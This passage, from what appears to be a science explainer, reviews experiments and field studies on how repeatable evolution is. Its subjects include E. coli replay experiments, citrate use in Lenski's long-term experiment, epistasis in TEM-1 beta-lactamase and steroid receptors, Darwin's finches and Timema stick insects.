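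Using three replicates of each clone makes it possible to separate chance from history. Replicates of the same clone share a history, so only chance can make them differ. After allowing for chance, differences between the clones' averages reflect their different histories. The table illustrates this for three clones, with invented figures for fitness and for cell size in arbitrary units.

| Clone | Fitness at start | Fitness of three replicates at end | Cell size at start | Cell size of three replicates at end |
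|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.70 | 1.15, 1.19, 1.23 | 0.60 | 0.66, 0.70, 0.74 |
| B | 0.90 | 1.18, 1.22, 1.26 | 0.80 | 0.82, 0.86, 0.90 |
| C | 1.10 | 1.21, 1.25, 1.29 | 1.00 | 0.98, 1.02, 1.06 |

The effect of selection is the change in overall average fitness, which rises by 0.32, from 0.90 to 1.22. Mutation and drift do not tend to raise fitness by themselves, so a consistent gain like this must come from selection.

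The effect of chance is the spread among replicates of the same clone. In this example the standard deviation is 0.04 for every clone.

To find the effect of history, take the average final fitness for each clone: 1.19, 1.22 and 1.25. The variance of these three numbers is 0.0009. Some of that is also chance, because averages of three replicates would differ a little even if the clones had been identical. The share due to chance is 0.04²/3, or about 0.0005. The remaining 0.0004 corresponds to a standard deviation of 0.02. At the start the clones had a standard deviation of 0.20, so nine-tenths of the historical difference has gone. (With real data, one would also have to subtract measurement error.)

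The same steps give a different answer for cell size, where most of the original difference between the clones remains. The standard deviation due to history falls only from 0.20 to 0.16. The average rises only from 0.80 to 0.86, and chance again contributes 0.04.

Travisano and colleagues found the same contrast in their real populations. Populations in identical environments reached similar fitness regardless of their history or later chance events, but history affected cell size more strongly than it affected fitness. A second experiment in the same paper gave the same result.

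The likely reason is that selection acts on cell size only so far as size affects fitness, and in these bacteria the two were only weakly correlated. A clone that grows badly on maltose has more to gain from mutations that improve its growth than one that already grows well, so their fitnesses converge. Their cell sizes need not converge, because a clone that started with large cells can evolve to grow better on maltose and still have large cells.

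This erasure of history applies to clones that had evolved separately for only 2,000 generations, all in the same environment. *Antibiotic susceptibility of Escherichia coli is affected by evolutionary history*, a 2026 paper, tested a longer separation. It started 24 populations from the LTEE's ancestor and five clones that had evolved separately for 50,000 generations. After another 1,000 generations with scarce carbon or scarce nitrogen, the populations' susceptibility to antibiotics still depended on their evolutionary history, but not on which element had been scarce. The clones had not been exposed to antibiotics in the experiment, so selection was not acting directly on these differences.

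### Many mutations for surviving heat

*The Molecular Diversity of Adaptive Convergence* (Tenaillon, Rodríguez-Verdugo and colleagues, 2012) reports a much larger parallel replay that measured repeatability at several levels. The team kept 115 populations of *E. coli* for 2,000 generations at 42.2°C, the highest temperature at which they could persist in the experiment. The founding clone had already adapted to the same medium at 37°C. The team then sequenced the genome of one clone from each population. Every population had become fitter, averaging 1.42 times the ancestor's fitness. Excluding one population that had evolved a high mutation rate, the team found 1,258 mutations in the other 114, about 11 in each.

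On average, any two populations shared 2.6% of their mutations, leaving out those that do not change a protein. They shared 20.2% of their mutated genes and 24.5% of their mutated operons, which are groups of neighbouring genes that the cell switches on together. The overlap was 31.5% for functional units, such as the parts of one protein complex.

The gene *ybaL* shows why the overlap rises. It had a different mutation in each of 65 populations. Many of these would have disabled the gene, which probably helped the bacteria in these conditions, and many different mutations can disable a gene. Selection therefore made a mutation in *ybaL* likely, while chance determined which one occurred. More surprisingly, many useful mutations also occurred in genes that the cell cannot do without, such as those for RNA polymerase, the enzyme that copies DNA into RNA. The team estimated that at least 850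 positions in the genome, and possibly several thousand, could yield a beneficial mutation. By contrast, the list of affected genes had almost stopped growing by the time they had sequenced all the populations, so further replicates would mostly have added new mutations in the same genes.

The populations also tended to follow one of two routes, with mutations either in *rpoB* and *rpoC*, which code for RNA polymerase, or in *rho*, which codes for a protein that stops transcription. Eighteen populations had mutations at one particular site in *rpoB* and 17 at one site in *rho*, but no population had both. The two routes led to the same average fitness.

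Selection explains only part of the overlap. Of the 119 large deletions in the experiment, 82 were identical in at least two populations, a much higher share than for single-letter changes. Many of these deletions ended at repeated stretches of DNA, where bacteria easily lose the section in between, so they probably recurred partly because they arise easily.

### Predictable fitness, unpredictable mutations

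Populations with different mutations might reach similar fitness because mutations help less in a fitter organism. Kryazhimskiy, Rice and colleagues (2014) tested this in *Global Epistasis Makes Adaptation Predictable Despite Sequence-Level Stochasticity*, using populations founded from 64 closely related genotypes of baker's yeast. The genotypes adapted at very different rates. According to a talk abstract published by the physics institute KITP (2013), a founder's initial fitness strongly predicted its rate of adaptation. But when the team sequenced 104 evolved clones, they found no sign that the founder's genotype limited which mutations its descendants acquired.

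The team then combined mutations and measured the resulting fitness. Beneficial mutations consistently gave smaller gains in fitter yeast, even when the genes involved had unrelated functions, a pattern called diminishing-returns epistasis. Suppose, again with invented figures, that every beneficial mutation closes a fifth of the gap between a strain's fitness and a maximum of 1.5. A strain at 1.0 gains 0.10 from its first mutation, and a strain at 1.2 gains 0.06. After five mutations each, the difference between them shrinks from 0.20 to about 0.07, whichever mutations they get. This may be why fitness converged in the maltose experiment. The fixed maximum is a simplification, since fitness in the LTEE populations has shown no maximum so far.

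Later theory offers a reason for the pattern. *Global epistasis emerges from a generic model of a complex trait* shows that diminishing returns arise in a model where many mutations interact in small, irregular ways, without any special mechanism linking the genes. Roughly speaking, a fit organism already has many favourable combinations of mutations, so a new mutation is more likely to disturb some of them. The model also predicts that harmful mutations do more damage in fitter organisms.

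The shape of the fitness curve carries over between species much more than the list of genes under selection does. *Parallel but distinct adaptive routes in the budding and fission yeasts*, which covers 10,000 generations of evolution, notes that experiments on bacteria, yeast, worms and flies have found no universal targets of selection. This may be partly because the species live in different laboratory environments. Even within one species, replays can diverge early. Bons, Chabas and colleagues (2026), in *Full-length genomes evolve in parallel in a long-term evolution experiment*, followed four populations of a virus that infects bacteria for 412 generations and sequenced more than 80,000 genomes. The same changes arose several times in separate populations, but each population had a largely different mix of genotypes.

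### Reversing selection in fruit flies

Bacteria in these experiments depend on new mutations to adapt, but animals that reproduce sexually usually start with existing genetic variation. Arnold, Greenspan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond fixation*, tested whether hundreds of generations of selection use up that variation. They used two kinds of fruit fly population with a shared ancestral population. The early-breeding flies had lived on a 10-day generation cycle, some for about 1,200 generations, and had evolved fast development and short lives. The late-breeding flies lived on a 28-day cycle. The researchers swapped the cycles, with ten replicate populations in each direction.

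After about 143 generations for flies switched to early breeding, and 51 for those switched to late breeding, death rates at each age no longer differed significantly from those of flies that had long lived on the same cycle. The timing of their development converged too. The team also tracked about 1.39 million variable DNA positions. At nearly 600,000 of them, variant frequencies changed differently in the two groups, mostly in opposite directions, and the changes were similar across the ten replicates in each group.

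At the end, no genomic position differed significantly between the switched flies and the long-established flies on the same cycle. But the team counted a difference only if the frequencies of a variant were at least 30 percentage points apart, so a variant at 40% in one group and 60% in the other would not count. The flies may well retain traces of their history that are too small for this test to detect.

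Early breeding had appeared to remove much of the flies' genetic variation, yet variation rebounded when selection reversed. More thorough sequencing found very rare variants at positions that had seemed to have only one. Each population had only about a thousand flies, so new beneficial mutations are unlikely to explain such a quick response. Arnold and colleagues suggest that selection had kept the variants in the population, because those that help early reproduction harm the fly in other ways and so never take over completely. Their results are consistent with this, but they measured whether the variants persisted and did not identify the harms of each one. Either way, these flies could evolve back because they still had the variants they needed, while a bacterial line that has lost a gene has no old copies from which to recover it.

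### From flasks to wild populations

Blount and colleagues surveyed 51 laboratory studies of 17 species. Thirty-five included parallel replays, five included replays from earlier ancestors, and 14 included populations with different pasts; some used more than one design. Populations usually changed in the same general direction and agreed most closely in fitness. Selection erased differences less completely the longer populations had been apart and the more their past environments had differed. The survey was not a formal meta-analysis, and Blount and colleagues chose the studies for variety, so we cannot use it to estimate what share of evolution is repeatable. Most studies also measured few traits under few conditions, so they may have missed differences like those on maltose.

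The large size of laboratory populations probably makes their evolution more repeatable than that of wild populations when it depends on new mutations. At the same mutation rate, a useful mutation that appears once every 50 generations among 10,000 fish appears about five times in every generation among five million bacteria. Most of the available single mutations therefore occur in a large population, and the best ones tend to spread, whereas a small population adapts through whichever useful mutation comes first.

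Wild populations usually start with plenty of genetic variation, which complicates the comparison. This variation makes them evolve alike if they share the same variants, as the sticklebacks did, and diverge if they don't. The flies in the reversal experiment all descended from one laboratory stock, so they are evidence only about populations that share variants.

Laboratory conditions are also simple and steady. Blount and colleagues expect populations to diverge more in environments with several foods or varied habitats, which offer more ways to succeed. But populations can diverge even in simple conditions. In one experiment they describe, five populations of algae evolved under raised carbon dioxide and produced two very different responses.

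Replicates from one founder also share their mutational tendencies as well as their environment, so some of the similarity in how they evolve may have little to do with selection. Li, Majic and Westmann (2026), in *Synthetic Approaches as Empirical Tools for Testing Evolutionary Theory*, describe experiments in which researchers altered the DNA-copying machinery of *E. coli* to change which kinds of mutation it tends to make. Strains that made more of the normally rare kinds had access to a wider range of beneficial mutations. In strains that made even more of the usual kinds, beneficial mutations were up to ten times scarcer. Wild species with different mutational tendencies could therefore respond differently to the same selection.

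Few replay experiments have been done in nature so far. Guppies have evolved slower life histories where there were no predators, and lizards restricted to narrow perches have evolved shorter limbs. Blount and colleagues think the early results show high repeatability but that it is too soon to generalise. The experiments are short, and they test changes in the size or timing of existing traits rather than the origin of new ones.

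Even the LTEE is short by the standards of natural history. Its 82,000 generations would take humans about two million years, at 25 years per generation, and most of the bacteria's more than 4,000 genes still have their original sequence in most or all of the populations. The lineages that biologists compare in nature have often been separate for far longer. In *Fitness of evolving bacterial populations is contingent on deep and shallow history*, Smith, Smith and colleagues found that both ancient ancestry and recent adaptation affected the fitness of bacterial populations, but only recent adaptation did so predictably. Similarly, when Moore and Woods let *E. coli* strains from different host animals evolve on glucose, the strains adapted at different rates, and their initial growth did not fully explain the differences.

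## How earlier mutations open and close later paths

Even in a constant environment, history can shape later evolution through epistasis, because earlier mutations change the effects of later ones. The biologist John Maynard Smith compared protein evolution to a word game, as Gong, Suchard and Bloom (2013) recall in *Stability-mediated epistasis constrains the evolution of an influenza protein*. Players turn one word into another a letter at a time, and every step must be a real word, as in WORD, WORE, GORE, GONE, GENE. All four letters have to change, so there are 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 24 possible orders, but only this one works. The last letter must change first, since GORD, WERD and WOND are not words. From WORE a player can also go to WERE, but gets stuck there because neither GERE nor WENE is a word.

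In evolution the steps are rarely all or nothing. The table gives invented fitness figures for two mutations, A and B.

| Genotype | Fitness |
|---|---|
| ab (start) | 1.00 |
| Ab | 1.04 |
| aB | 0.97 |
| AB | 1.10 |

If mutation A comes first, fitness rises from 1.00 to 1.04 and then to 1.10 when B is added. If B comes first, fitness falls to 0.97 before it can rise. B lowers fitness by 3% on its own but raises it by almost 6% in an organism that already has A. Biologists call this sign epistasis, because the effect of B changes from negative to positive. AB is the only fitness peak, so selection can take a population from ab to AB, but it favours only the order in which A comes first.

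A valley like this is a much bigger obstacle for a small population than for a large one. Suppose each mutation arises once per million cells per generation. Selection then keeps aB at a frequency of about one cell in 30,000, the mutation rate divided by the 3% loss of fitness. In a population of a billion bacteria, about 33,000 cells have B without A at any time, and A will arise in one of them roughly every 30 generations. In a population of 10,000, there is usually no such cell, and A would arise in one only about once every three million generations.

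### Five mutations and 120 orders

Many bacteria resist penicillin and related antibiotics with beta-lactamases, enzymes that break the drugs down. A common one, TEM-1, does little against cefotaxime, a later drug of the same family, but five mutations together make the enzyme highly effective against it. In *Darwinian Evolution Can Follow Only Very Few Mutational Paths to Fitter Proteins* (2006), Weinreich, Delaney and colleagues built all 32 combinations of the five mutations, put each into *E. coli* and measured the lowest concentration of cefotaxime that stopped growth. That concentration was 0.088 micrograms per millilitre with none of the mutations and about 4,100 with all five.

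Five mutations can occur in 5! = 120 orders. Weinreich and colleagues counted an order as open to selection only if every mutation raised resistance when it was added, and only 18 of the 120 passed. In the starting enzyme, only two of the five mutations raise resistance: G238S, which replaces the amino acid glycine with serine at position 238, and E104K. Each mutation comes first in 24 of the 120 orders, so the 72 orders that begin with one of the other three fail at the first step.

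One of those three is M182T. If G238S comes first, the concentration needed to stop growth rises from 0.088 to 1.4, and adding M182T raises it to 32. If M182T comes first, the concentration goes from 0.088 to 0.063, which is not a statistically significant change. It reaches 32 only when G238S is added. The order matters because G238S makes the enzyme better at breaking down cefotaxime but also less stable and more likely to clump. M182T makes the enzyme more stable, which is of little use until another mutation has made it unstable.

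Gong and colleagues found the same mechanism in a natural lineage. They reconstructed 39 mutations in the evolution of one influenza protein and put each one separately into the original protein. Several that had spread in nature without apparent harm were harmful in the original protein. These mutations made the protein less stable, and in the natural lineage stabilising mutations had come before or alongside them.

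Some of the 18 open orders are much more likely than others. Weinreich and colleagues assumed that mutations are rare enough for each to spread through the population before the next arises. If every helpful mutation is equally likely to spread next, four orders account for half of all outcomes. Under the more realistic assumption that mutations with larger benefits are more likely to spread, two orders account for half. With equal chances, the most likely order begins with G238S, E104K and A42G. Swapping E104K and A42G makes the order only a third as likely, because A42G is the only helpful mutation after G238S and E104K, but there are three after G238S and A42G, and E104K has to spread before the other two.

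Epistasis therefore rules out most orders of mutation here, which makes the actual order easier to predict. Someone with the 32 measurements could name two to four orders and expect the actual one to be among them about half the time. Weinreich and colleagues concluded that protein evolution might be surprisingly repetitive.

That conclusion calls for caution because the five mutations were chosen as a combination already known to work, so the forecast assumes the end point. It also leaves out some routes. Roy (2009), in *Probing Evolutionary Repeatability*, reanalysed the same kind of data and found that more paths open up if mutations with no effect on resistance can also spread. If a lineage can lose mutations as well as gain them, there are about 18 billion routes through the 32 genotypes, and 27 of them increase resistance at every step, compared with 18 when mutations can only be gained.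 *Adaptation in protein fitness landscapes is facilitated by indirect paths*, a study of a different protein, found that evolution was again most likely to follow one of a few direct paths, but that detours made adaptation easier.

The end point can also be harder to predict than it was for this enzyme, whose 32 genotypes have a single peak. *Fitness Trade-Offs in the Evolution of Dihydrofolate Reductase and Drug Resistance* simulated the evolution of resistance in the malaria parasite, with 100,000 runs on each of 750 versions of the landscape. The five most common paths accounted for about 80% of the probability, but the runs ended at three different peaks. About 88% reached a triple mutant and 5% a quintuple mutant, both highly resistant, while 7% stopped at a double mutant that ranked only fifth in resistance.

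Larger fitness maps show many more uphill paths. Li and colleagues describe one based on fitness measurements of more than 260,000 versions of the corresponding enzyme in *E. coli*. It had numerous local peaks, yet many uphill paths led to the highest one. They suggest that such ruggedness may make evolution less predictable without trapping it, since different populations can climb different peaks. The proportion of open paths in one small set of mutations is therefore a poor guide to evolution as a whole. The finding that a few of the available paths tend to be much more likely than the rest is more robust.

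### A receptor that could not easily go back

The biologist Joseph Thornton's group studies epistasis over hundreds of millions of years of evolution by reconstructing ancient proteins. They compare the versions of a protein found in living species, use the family tree to infer an ancestor's most probable sequence, make the gene for it and test the protein in the laboratory.

Bridgham, Ortlund and Thornton (2009), in *An epistatic ratchet constrains the direction of glucocorticoid receptor evolution*, used this method to test whether evolution can run backwards. The glucocorticoid receptor is a protein that switches genes on when the stress hormone cortisol binds to it. The version in the last common ancestor of sharks and bony fish also responded to two other hormones, aldosterone and DOC. Over about the next 40 million years, 37 of the receptor's amino acids changed and it became specific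 to cortisol. Introducing seven of those changes into the older protein was enough to make it specific to cortisol.

When the team undid those seven changes in the receptor to try to restore its original function, it no longer responded to any hormone. Five of the other 30 changes were the cause. When the researchers undid these as well, the receptor again responded to all three hormones, though with slightly less sensitivity than the original.

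The structure of the protein explains why. One of the seven changes moved a helix, a coiled section of the protein that borders the pocket where the hormone sits. In the older receptor, nearby amino acids had held the helix in its earlier position. Once the helix had moved, those amino acids could change without harm or even with some benefit, and five did. These five changes made the old position unstable. The changes must have happened in roughly this order, because the five badly damage the older receptor if they come before the helix has moved.

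Natural selection would have great difficulty restoring the receptor's old function. Undoing the five changes first doesn't bring back any of that function, and most combinations make the receptor worse. Four of the five also help only when undone in pairs. Selection for the old function would therefore have nothing to favour until several useless or harmful changes had accumulated. Bridgham and colleagues put the probability of such a reversal at virtually zero and called the five changes a ratchet, after the device that turns in only one direction.

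Their experiment rules out the direct route back to the old structure. Other mutations might in theory restore it, but they would have to do several things at once. A lineage might also regain the old function with a different structure. Bridgham and colleagues expect ratchets where a new function required several interacting changes, and easy reversal where one change was enough. Results from other studies are mixed. *Reverse evolution leads to genotypic incompatibility despite functional and active site convergence* describes an enzyme that researchers selected back towards an earlier function, breaking down the insecticide paraoxon. The enzyme regained that function through both reversals and new mutations. When the researchers discarded every variant with a reversal, activity rose 70-fold over five rounds and then stalled. The fruit flies in the previous section reverted more easily because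 the old gene variants were still in the population.

### Hundreds of solutions that never evolved

The ratchet shows that a protein's past limits what it can do next, but not whether the receptor's actual history was the only one possible, or the best. Starr, Picton and Thornton (2017) addressed this question in *Alternate evolutionary histories in the sequence space of an ancient protein*, using another part of the steroid receptors, which binds DNA. The ancestral receptor recognised one DNA sequence, and after its gene duplicated, one copy came to recognise a different one. Three amino acid changes where the protein contacts DNA caused this switch, but they worked only because of eleven changes elsewhere that strengthened the protein's binding to DNA in general. Biologists call such enabling changes permissive mutations.

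The team began with the ancestral protein plus the eleven permissive changes. They made all 160,000 (20⁴) combinations of the 20 amino acids at four positions, the three that had changed and one beside them, and measured in yeast how well each version bound the two DNA sequences. Besides the version that evolved, 828 others bound the new sequence at least as well as it did and did not respond to the old one. Of these, 64 were within three mutations of the ancestor, and the real outcome was three mutations away. When the team allowed only paths on which binding to the new sequence improved at every step, several alternatives were more likely than the real outcome.

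Even so, more than 90% of the versions that recognised the old sequence could switch to the new one in three steps or fewer. But most pairs of starting versions led to completely different sets of solutions. So a biologist could have predicted that selection would produce the new function, but would have had almost no chance of predicting which amino acids would be involved.

Without the eleven permissive changes, the ancestor would have needed at least five steps to gain the new function, including some that do not improve it. Selection for the new function could not have driven the steps that don't improve it, so they would have had to spread by chance or for some other reason. Whichever of them spread would have determined which solutions became available.

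The living descendants of this receptor all keep the version that evolved, but a sequence that has stayed the same for a very long time is weak evidence that it was the best one available when it evolved. Any of the alternatives could also have become fixed in place if later changes had come to depend on it, as happened in the hormone receptor. Still, the experiment can't exclude some advantage that binding tests in yeast do not measure. Li and colleagues make the same point about laboratory maps in general, since a version that works in yeast may fail in an animal.

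### Separating chance from history in proteins

Starr and colleagues mapped possibilities but did not let the proteins evolve. In *Contingency and chance erase necessity in the experimental evolution of ancestral proteins*, Xie, Pu and colleagues (2021) let ancestral proteins evolve, using a design much like that of the maltose experiment.

The experiment used the BCL-2 family, proteins that help control whether a cell kills itself. Some members bind two partner proteins, BID and NOXA, and others bind only BID. The researchers put six ancient and modern proteins under selection, three to lose their binding to NOXA and three to gain it. The gene for each protein was carried by a virus that could reproduce only if the protein bound the right partner. Each protein had four replicate runs, and each run lasted four days, or about 100 rounds of viral reproduction.

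All 24 runs evolved the required binding, but mostly through different mutations. Across the runs, 100 different amino acid changes reached more than 5% of a population, and 73 of them appeared in only one run. Only four arose in more than one run from more than one starting protein. The more distantly related two starting proteins were, the less their mutations overlapped, and the most distant pairs shared almost none. Over such distances, history mattered more than chance. Xie and colleagues propose that many sets of mutations can produce the same binding, and that the changes each protein had already accumulated altered which sets would work.

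Repeated success was likely in this experiment because selection was intense, the mutation rate was artificially high and the target was a modest change in an existing ability. We cannot infer from these results how often natural populations would evolve the same function.

### How quickly predictions decay

If history changes the effects of mutations, measurements on one protein should predict the effects in its relatives less well as they diverge. In *Epistatic drift causes gradual decay of predictability in protein evolution*, Park, Metzger and Thornton (2022) measured how fast this decline happens. They studied the DNA-binding part of the steroid receptors in seven reconstructed ancestors and two living species, covering 700 million years. In each, they made every possible single amino acid change, 19 alternatives at each of 76 positions, and measured how well the protein still worked.

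For 60% of the mutations, the effect differed significantly between the nine proteins, and for 22% it changed direction. For about 92% of the mutations whose effects changed, the change was gradual and fitted a random walk, in which the effect shifts a little with each difference that accumulates and is as likely to shift up as down. On average, a single amino acid change in the protein's history altered the effects of about 60 other possible mutations.

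Park and colleagues summarise the loss of predictability with a half-life, as physicists do for radioactive decay. If h is the sequence divergence at which the correlation between a mutation's past and present effects has fallen by half, the expected correlation at divergence d is

r = 2^(−d/h).

Suppose the half-life, h, is 25% divergence. The correlation between the old and new measurements is then 0.5 after 25% divergence and 0.25 after 50%. At 50%, the old measurement accounts for only about 6% of the variation in the new one (0.25 squared). Half-lives ranged from 3% divergence to practically infinite. For about a quarter of the mutations, effects in the ancestor of all steroid receptors were almost no help in predicting effects in the modern human protein. Another 54% kept their original effects throughout.

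The 54% of mutations whose effects stayed much the same include many that badly damage every version of the protein. Only 5% of all mutations had a mild or helpful effect that stayed much the same. A biologist can therefore confidently predict that a lineage will avoid certain changes, but must regularly revise the list of changes it might accept. Among short-lived mutations, 90% of those the first steroid receptor could have tolerated became intolerable in at least one descendant, and 55% of those it could not have tolerated later became tolerable.

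Some studies find epistasis less disruptive. *Origins and breadth of pairwise epistasis in an α-helix of β-lactamase TEM-1* reports that interactions in the resistance enzyme Weinreich and colleagues used can be partly recovered from the sequences of distant relatives. This suggests that the causes of these interactions last a long time, and that measurements from one protein might help predict another. Schmelkin, Chung and colleagues (2026), in *Epistasis plays a limited role in driving entrenchment during neutral protein evolution*, question how much epistasis contributes to entrenchment, in which a change becomes harder to reverse as others build up around it. Metzger, Park and colleagues (2024), in *Epistasis facilitates functional evolution in an ancient transcription factor*, reanalyzed the steroid receptor data and concluded that epistasis there opens more paths to new functions than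 it closes, because it places versions with different functions close together.

These results conflict less than their titles suggest. Epistasis can make new functions easy to evolve while making it hard to predict which sequence will provide them. The stability of interactions also varies between proteins and between mutations, so there is probably no general figure for how far ahead we can predict evolution.

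### One population in twelve

The best-known example of history opening a path is in a whole organism, the bacterium *E. coli*. It normally cannot feed on citrate when oxygen is present, a trait microbiologists use to help identify the species. The medium in Lenski's long-term experiment has always contained much more citrate than glucose, so all twelve populations lived with a large supply of food they could not use. One evolved the ability to use it after more than 31,000 generations. Blount and colleagues report that the other eleven still had not after more than 65,000.

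Such a long wait could mean that the trait needs one extremely rare mutation, which any of the populations could have got at any time, or that it needs an ordinary mutation that does little unless others have come before it. Zachary Blount, Christina Borland and Richard Lenski tested this in 2008 by replaying the successful population from frozen samples. None of 8.4 trillion ancestral cells produced a citrate user, and neither did 9 trillion cells from samples taken in the first 15,000 generations. Samples from generation 20,000 onwards did so several times, although most replays from those samples also failed. By about that point the population had evidently acquired something that made the trait more likely.

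Genome sequencing later identified the mutation that turned the trait on. *E. coli* already has a gene, *citT*, for a protein that brings citrate into the cell, but it normally uses the gene only without oxygen. In the successful population, a stretch of DNA had been duplicated, with the copy right beside the original. This placed a copy of *citT* next to a promoter (a DNA switch) that is active when oxygen is present. The first cells with this arrangement grew poorly on citrate. Later mutations, including extra copies of the new arrangement, made them grow much better on it, and the population became larger and more diverse.

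In *Innovation in an E. coli evolution experiment is contingent on maintaining adaptive potential until competition subsides* (2018), Dacia Leon, Simon D'Alton and colleagues asked why citrate use had taken so long to evolve. They recreated the first citrate mutation in strains from throughout the population's first 31,500 generations and measured whether it helped. It was slightly beneficial even in the original ancestor. But early in the experiment many other mutations gave larger gains on glucose, and because bacteria in this experiment do not exchange genes, lineages with different mutations compete until one displaces the others. If the citrate mutation gave an advantage of 1% per generation and a rival mutation 10%, for example, the rival lineage would have grown about 8,000 times as much (e⁹) after 100 generations.

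Then some of the mutations that spread because they improved growth on glucose made the citrate mutation harmful. It had a realistic chance of spreading only after further mutations had made it beneficial again and large gains on glucose had become rare. So for part of the 30,000 generations leading up to citrate use, adaptation to glucose was moving the population further away from it.

### Was the long wait an artefact?

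Dustin Van Hofwegen, Carolyn Hovde and Scott Minnich (2016), in *Rapid Evolution of Citrate Utilization by Escherichia coli by Direct Selection Requires citT and dctA*, argued that the trait was rare because of the conditions of Lenski's experiment. They grew ordinary *E. coli* on citrate with little or no other food, so cells that could use it had an overwhelming advantage. They isolated 46 independent citrate users, the earliest after 12 generations, and efficient ones appeared within 100. The mutations were extra copies of *citT* and a new promoter for it, the same kinds as in Lenski's population. The three concluded that the trait's evolution was not a unique event and involved no new gene function, and they disputed the suggestion that the citrate users were becoming a new species.

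Lenski and Blount accepted the data but rejected the conclusion. Their claim had been about populations evolving mainly on glucose. In the replays, late samples evolved the trait more often than early samples under the same conditions, and an experiment under different conditions cannot account for that difference. They had also never claimed that *E. coli* in general could not evolve the trait.

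On this point the reply seems right. Stronger selection changes which paths are open, so a trait can depend on history in one environment and arise readily in another. The two sets of results support each other. If the citrate mutation is slightly useful in the ancestor, as Leon and colleagues found, we would expect it to spread quickly when citrate is almost the only food. Van Hofwegen and colleagues do correct the common reading that *E. coli* needed tens of thousands of generations of preparation before it could evolve the trait at all.

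The dispute over novelty is partly about words, because both sides agree that the bacteria began to use an old transporter in the presence of oxygen. Many innovations probably begin with an existing part becoming active at a new time or place, and the citrate case shows that a single such change can give a population access to a large unused resource. It also shows that a useful innovation can be one mutation away and still fail to evolve for thousands of generations because selection favours something else more. It is much weaker evidence about innovations that need many new parts, such as eyes or nervous systems. The difficult question there is whether each intermediate stage was useful, and a bacterium that already had its citrate transporter could skip most of those stages.

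## Why forecasts fail when environments change

Laboratory experimenters usually choose an environment and keep it constant, so they know in advance what selection will favour. Wild populations face droughts, new predators and changing food supplies, which can shift the direction of selection. To forecast their evolution, a biologist has to predict the future environment as well as its effects on the organisms.

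The breeder's equation, R = h²S, multiplies the selection on the parents, S, by the heritability, h², to predict the change in their offspring, R. Suppose finch beaks average 9.0 mm in depth and the survivors of a drought average 9.5 mm, so that S is 0.5 mm. If h² is 0.7, the next generation should average 9.35 mm. This forecast is useful, but somebody has to measure the survivors first, and the equation doesn't predict next year's selection.

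If h² stays constant, the total change over n generations is

h²(S₁ + S₂ + … + Sₙ).

Repeating the first year's value ten times gives a change of 3.5 mm and a beak 12.5 mm deep. If the ten values are instead 0.5, −0.4, 0, 0.1, −0.5, 0.3, 0, −0.2, 0.4 and −0.1, they add up to 0.1 mm, and the total change is only 0.07 mm.

A forecaster who knows how much selection usually varies can at least give a range. If S averages zero, has a standard deviation of 0.3 mm and is independent from one generation to the next, then with a heritability of 0.7 the standard deviation of the total change after n generations is 0.7 × 0.3 × √n mm. That is 0.21 mm after one generation, 0.66 mm after ten and 2.1 mm after a hundred. The best single forecast is no change, but its likely error grows with each generation. In reality, selection against extreme beaks would eventually stop the range from widening. Heritability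 can also change, because selection removes some variants and interbreeding brings in others.

### Thirty years of Darwin's finches

Grant and Grant (2002), in *Unpredictable Evolution in a 30-Year Study of Darwin's Finches*, tested both kinds of forecast on the Galápagos island of Daphne Major. Every year from 1973, they marked and measured medium ground finches and cactus finches. They combined six measurements into body size, beak size and beak shape, all highly heritable in these birds (h² between 0.5 and 0.9).

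The short-term forecasts worked across ten episodes of clear selection on the beak. Each forecast multiplied the strength of selection by the heritability to predict the change in the next generation. The correlation between predicted and observed change was 0.83, so the predictions accounted for about 69% of the variation in observed change.

Over 30 years, selection acted on body size about once every three years in each species. In the ground finch, it favoured larger and smaller birds equally often. Drought was a major cause, because a shortage of rain changes which seeds are available in the dry season. During the drought of the late 1970s, large birds survived better in both species. The ground finch's average beak size fell, rose sharply and then fell again more slowly, so measuring the birds only in the first and last years would have missed most of the change.

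Selection on the cactus finch repeatedly favoured large bodies and never clearly favoured small beaks, yet by the end of the study the species was smaller and had blunter beaks. This was partly because of interbreeding with the ground finch, which began with a change in the weather. In 1983 an exceptionally long wet season let vines smother the cactus bushes whose seeds and flowers the cactus finches ate. Many females died because males dominate them in competition for food, leaving more males than females. When breeding resumed in 1987 after two years of drought, all 23 female cactus finches paired with males of their own species, but two of the 115 female ground finches paired with cactus finch males. Finches choose mates largely by the song they learned from their fathers, so all the hybrid offspring later bred with cactus finches and passed on ground finch genes. The variance of beak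 shape in the cactus finch more than doubled between 1973 and 2001. When Grant and Grant removed the known hybrids and their first-generation offspring from the data, the increase largely disappeared and the average beak had changed less.

Nobody could have used the breeder's equation in 1973 to foresee those two pairings. Grant and Grant conclude that the size and beak shape of both species in 2001 were unpredictable at the start. They add that if they had stopped the study after ten years, they would have found only one difference from the starting point, in the ground finch's beak size.

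Their results also help measure how much less accurate forecasts are when the forecaster does not yet know how selection will act. Nosil, Villoutreix and colleagues (2018), in *Natural selection and the predictability of evolution in Timema stick insects*, fitted a statistical model to the early years of a series of yearly measurements and used it to predict changes in the later years. For the finches and two well-studied moths, forecasts three to ten years ahead had an r² (the share of variation they account for) between 0.03 and 0.18. Adding rainfall to the model raised r² by about 0.08 for the ground finch and did not improve it for the cactus finch. These figures aren't strictly comparable with the 69%, which came from ten episodes of clear selection, but the gap is large enough to suggest that most of the difficulty is in predicting selection.

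### A stripe that biologists can forecast

The same team found that one trait of the stick insect *Timema cristinae* is much more predictable than another. This wingless Californian insect lives for one season, so each year is a generation. It has three forms: green with a white stripe, plain green, and dark. Birds and lizards have trouble seeing the striped form on the needle-like leaves of one host shrub and the plain green form on the broad leaves of another. The dark form is well hidden on the stems of both.

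At one site with 18 unbroken years of records, forecasts of changes in the share of dark insects had an r² of only 0.14. Forecasts of changes in the share of striped insects among the green ones had an r² of 0.86. Their r² was above 0.95 at three to five years ahead and still above 0.80 after a decade.

Some selection pressures seem to favor the dark form, while others work against it. It became more common in years with warm springs, perhaps because plants were browner and hid it better, but in the laboratory dark insects tolerated heat less well than green ones. The dark insects also had fewer fungal infections and mated more successfully. Forecasting the dark form's future would require knowing the weather and the combined effect of all these pressures.

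The stripe is easier to predict because selection on it depends mainly on how common it is among the insects. Birds probably learn to look for whichever form is common, so the fitness of the striped form falls as its frequency rises. An increase one year therefore tends to be followed by a decrease the next. To test this, Nosil's team released 1,000 insects on bushes in the wild, with striped insects making up either 20% or 80% of each group. Where striped insects were rare, they had a large survival advantage and increased in all ten groups. Where they were common, they lost that advantage, but selection did not clearly act against them.

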